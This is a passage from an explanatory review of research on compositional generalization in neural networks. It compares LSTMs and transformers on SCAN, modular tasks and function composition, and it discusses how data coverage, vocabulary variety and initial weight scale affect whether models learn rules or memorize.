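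Performance on new combinations improved until it was nearly perfect as the number of training tasks and the size of the network grew, even though a larger network has more room to memorize. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a feedforward network can solve all the combinations using a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorizing them would take exponentially many.

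The result held even when the task description consisted only of worked examples. The network, which had no attention, inferred the task from these examples, and its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the correct outputs for new combinations of modules. A linear readout could identify the modules from the network's third hidden layer but not from the examples themselves. The inputs had a fixed size, however, so the network didn't have to find anything in a sequence of varying length, where attention might help most.

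Success also depended on which combinations appeared in training. The network can't learn a module that never appears. Training must also connect the modules, so no group of them can appear only in isolation from the rest. SCAN's "jump" test breaks this second condition because "jump" appears only on its own. This explains why LSTMs and ordinary transformers both failed the test, and the explanation doesn't depend on either architecture. It doesn't work for the "around right" test, which meets the condition because "around" appears with "left" and "right" appears in other commands.

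More data of the same kind may not be enough for models to learn recombination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the amount of data from its variety and found that variety drove recombination in vision models. *-CFQ* (2020), which extended the benchmark of questions and database queries, reports that more data kept helping, but recombination stayed difficult at every training size.

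The number of different parts may also matter. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained robots to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always using a third of the possible commands for training. With 180 possible commands, the robots succeeded on 85.1% of the new ones, but with 48 they succeeded on only 29%. The larger vocabulary also provided more training commands, 60 compared with 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training data. SCAN has only two directions, "left" and "right", so training on it does little to make a network treat direction as a role that other words could fill. This could have contributed to the LSTM's failure on "around right", though the transformer learned that combination from the same small vocabulary.

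### New combinations that aren't new functions

Transformers still depend heavily on what their training data covers. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. The researchers then tested the models on sequences that had not appeared in training.

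Some of these new sequences gave the same results as familiar ones. Finding the most frequent letter and then sorting, for instance, is the same as just finding the most frequent letter. When every test sequence of six functions had an equivalent in training, networks that gave only the final answer were 70% accurate. When none had, accuracy fell to 4%. (Two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same answer for at least 1% of inputs, so the second test excluded even weak overlap.)

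The researchers also used functions that replace each letter according to a random table. Different sequences of these functions almost never have the same effect. Networks that gave only the final answer scored zero on new sequences, even with two functions. Networks trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect. Both kinds did worse when a function appeared in different positions in the test than in training.

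The results probably differ from those of Redhardt and colleagues because the two studies combine parts differently. Redhardt and colleagues add modules together in one step, while Pruthi and colleagues apply functions in sequence, each to the output of the one before. Scaling up the data and the network worked for the first type of combination, but that doesn't show it would work for the second. The experiments with sequences used only six functions, and a 12-layer transformer showed a similar pattern to the 3-layer one.

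SCAN has equivalent commands too. "Walk twice and run" requires the same actions as "run after walk twice", so when a random 80% of commands are in training, many test commands have an equivalent there. This may have helped the LSTM on that split. But it also did well after training on only 4% of commands, when few test commands could have had an equivalent in training, so it must have learned more than how to match equivalent commands.

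### The same data with different starting weights

Even with good coverage, whether a network learns a rule or memorizes can depend on how training begins. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to apply two operations to a number. The four possible operations were adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Training included 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and left out the two that combine subtracting 2 with subtracting 8. Both of those operations still appeared in other pairs, so the training data connected all four operations.

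The researchers varied the size of the starting weights, which they drew at random with a standard deviation of

1 / d^γ

where d is the number of inputs to a layer. With 256 inputs, increasing γ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the typical starting weight from about 0.06 to 0.004. Networks with large starting weights mostly memorized and did badly even on new examples of familiar pairs. With smaller weights, they learned the familiar pairs but failed on the two new ones. With still smaller weights, they learned the individual operations and got the new pairs right as well. Stronger weight decay, which also shortened the delay in grokking, favored the rule too.

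Zhang and colleagues suggest that small starting weights favor simpler solutions. Learning four operations is simpler than learning 14 pairs separately, and only the simpler solution covers the missing pairs. The architecture and training examples were the same throughout, so failing on new combinations doesn't show that a network can't recombine what it has learned. The experiment used transformers, though, and we don't know whether smaller starting weights would have helped the LSTMs of 2018.

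### Failures that may not need attention to explain them

Some of the older failures have a plausible explanation that doesn't refer to attention, but the evidence for these explanations varies considerably.

| Older failure | Best explanation without attention | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" after training on it alone | Training never combined the word with others | Probably |
| "Around" with "right" | Unsuitable training settings | Unclear |
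| Recall with 40 symbols | Training succeeds only in a narrow range of settings | For much of the failure |
| Late tokens in ordinary text | The training signal fades | Possibly |
| Recalling more than the state can hold | None | No |
| Falling behind as general language models | Slow training and few large attempts | For part of the gap |

The capacity bound is the only limit that better training can't overcome, but most of the inputs on which LSTMs failed were too short for it to apply.

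"Around right" remains the strongest evidence that attention helps with recombination, because gaps in the data can't explain why the transformer succeeded and the LSTM didn't. Unsuitable settings for the LSTM could still explain the difference.

For late tokens, the training and attention explanations overlap, because attention gives a network both a way to look back at earlier tokens and a short path for the training signal. DeltaNet's reliability suggests that a recurrent network can have the short path without being able to look back. Training LSTMs that differ only in the starting values of their forget gates, and measuring loss at each position in the text, would also help separate the two explanations.

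The estimates of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, in general language modeling, LSTMs would have reached the same loss as transformers a few years later. They cite research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a disadvantage of 77 times corresponds to about three years of growth, and their extrapolated gap of 352 times for 2023 corresponds to about four. But these figures count arithmetic operations rather than time. An LSTM has to run its operations in a long sequence, so the real delay would probably have been longer.
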